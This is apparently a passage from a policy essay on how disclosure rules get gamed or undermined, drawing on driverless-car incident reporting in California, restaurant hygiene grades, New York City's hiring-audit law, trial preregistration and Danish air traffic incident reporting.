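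The new rules also extend reporting to cars in commercial service, which the old disengagement reports left out. This was a large omission, since companies drove about 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, while Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

Another recent rule depends on the company even more. California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly notes that there is no set penalty. The state could fix the first of these problems by requiring police to send every notice to the DMV directly.

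### Gaming the measure

Once a number affects a company's income or reputation, people inside or outside the company find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures. Ho analysed inspection records in *Fudging the nudge* and found that restaurant hygiene grading in San Diego led to grade inflation. An inspector who knows that a B will drive away a restaurant's customers may prefer to overlook a dirty shelf. In New York, inspectors' scores were so inconsistent that a grade could depend on which inspector visited.

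Ho proposes publishing the detailed inspection records behind the grades, so that researchers and journalists can test whether the grades mean anything. His own study is evidence that this can work, since he used such records to expose the inflation. For driverless cars, this would mean publishing the speed and location of each hard-braking event, not only the annual count. A company might still tune its cars to brake just below the threshold, but anyone with access to the milder events as well could then see a cluster at 4.9 metres per second squared.

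Several measures are also harder to game than one. If a company makes its cars brake less to improve its braking figures, they will tend to have more collisions, and the same regulator receives both reports.

### Burying readers in documents

A company can comply with a disclosure rule while making sure that hardly anyone finds the information. The students in New York often gave up looking for a notice or an audit after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers had put the audit in a website footer, others among privacy policies and diversity reports. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were actual audits. None explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

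Defenders of disclosure reply that officials should put the information where people make the decision. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, so the display seems to have changed how restaurants behaved as well as what customers chose.

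This is a good answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider where the choice is simple and alternatives are close by, but it applies less well to hiring. A diner can easily walk to another restaurant, but an applicant who needs work may apply regardless of the alert. Her interests depend more on an official reading the audit, and an official with enough time and training can handle a long document.

### Publishing only good results

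Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. But people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the search for reports began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

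The results from the later collection are less favorable. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count the audit in that 53%. Neither collection can include unpublished audits.

Employers have an understandable motive not to publish their audit results. Breaking New York City's Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A published impact ratio of 0.6 might become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The audit itself can also be selective. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law allows auditors to leave out particular periods of historical data if they disclose the choice.

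Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. Some employers replace last year's audit with this year's at the same web address. A central archive would prevent that, but it would not reveal which employers never file. The law could also require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and an inspector could expose a false denial.

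Medicine offers evidence that registering research in advance changes which results get reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published from 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, 2 did. Other things changed over the same years, but the fall is so large that a reduction in selective reporting probably explains part of it. Like Kroll's commitments, registration makes people fix the rule before they see the results, so they cannot choose whichever rule makes them look best.

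### Reporting less once reports are punished

A company that expects its reports to bring fines or lawsuits will look for reasons not to make them. It may define events narrowly, avoid collecting data, or leave a voluntary scheme, as many AI developers did when they declined to submit reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Punishing companies too readily for what they report can therefore leave the authority knowing less than before.

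Aviation usually encourages reporting by protecting the people who report. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, said that controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. The increase suggests that the old system had missed many incidents, but it does not establish that flying became safer. The protection did not cover gross negligence, and controllers could still be punished for failing to report.

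Limits on immunity for self-reporting matter more for a company than for an air traffic controller. A robotaxi firm that could escape every penalty by filing a form would have little reason to fix its cars. A sensible rule would treat a prompt and complete report of a near miss leniently and an omission severely. Under such a rule, Cruise would have risked more by omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian than by reporting it.

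Employers in New York have no such protection. According to Wright and colleagues, no federal body has promised leniency to a company that must publish a poor audit under local law. The city could at least not penalise an employer that posts a low ratio and corrects the tool within, say, six months. But it should not keep the audit out of court, because an applicant the tool rejected in the meantime may have no other evidence.
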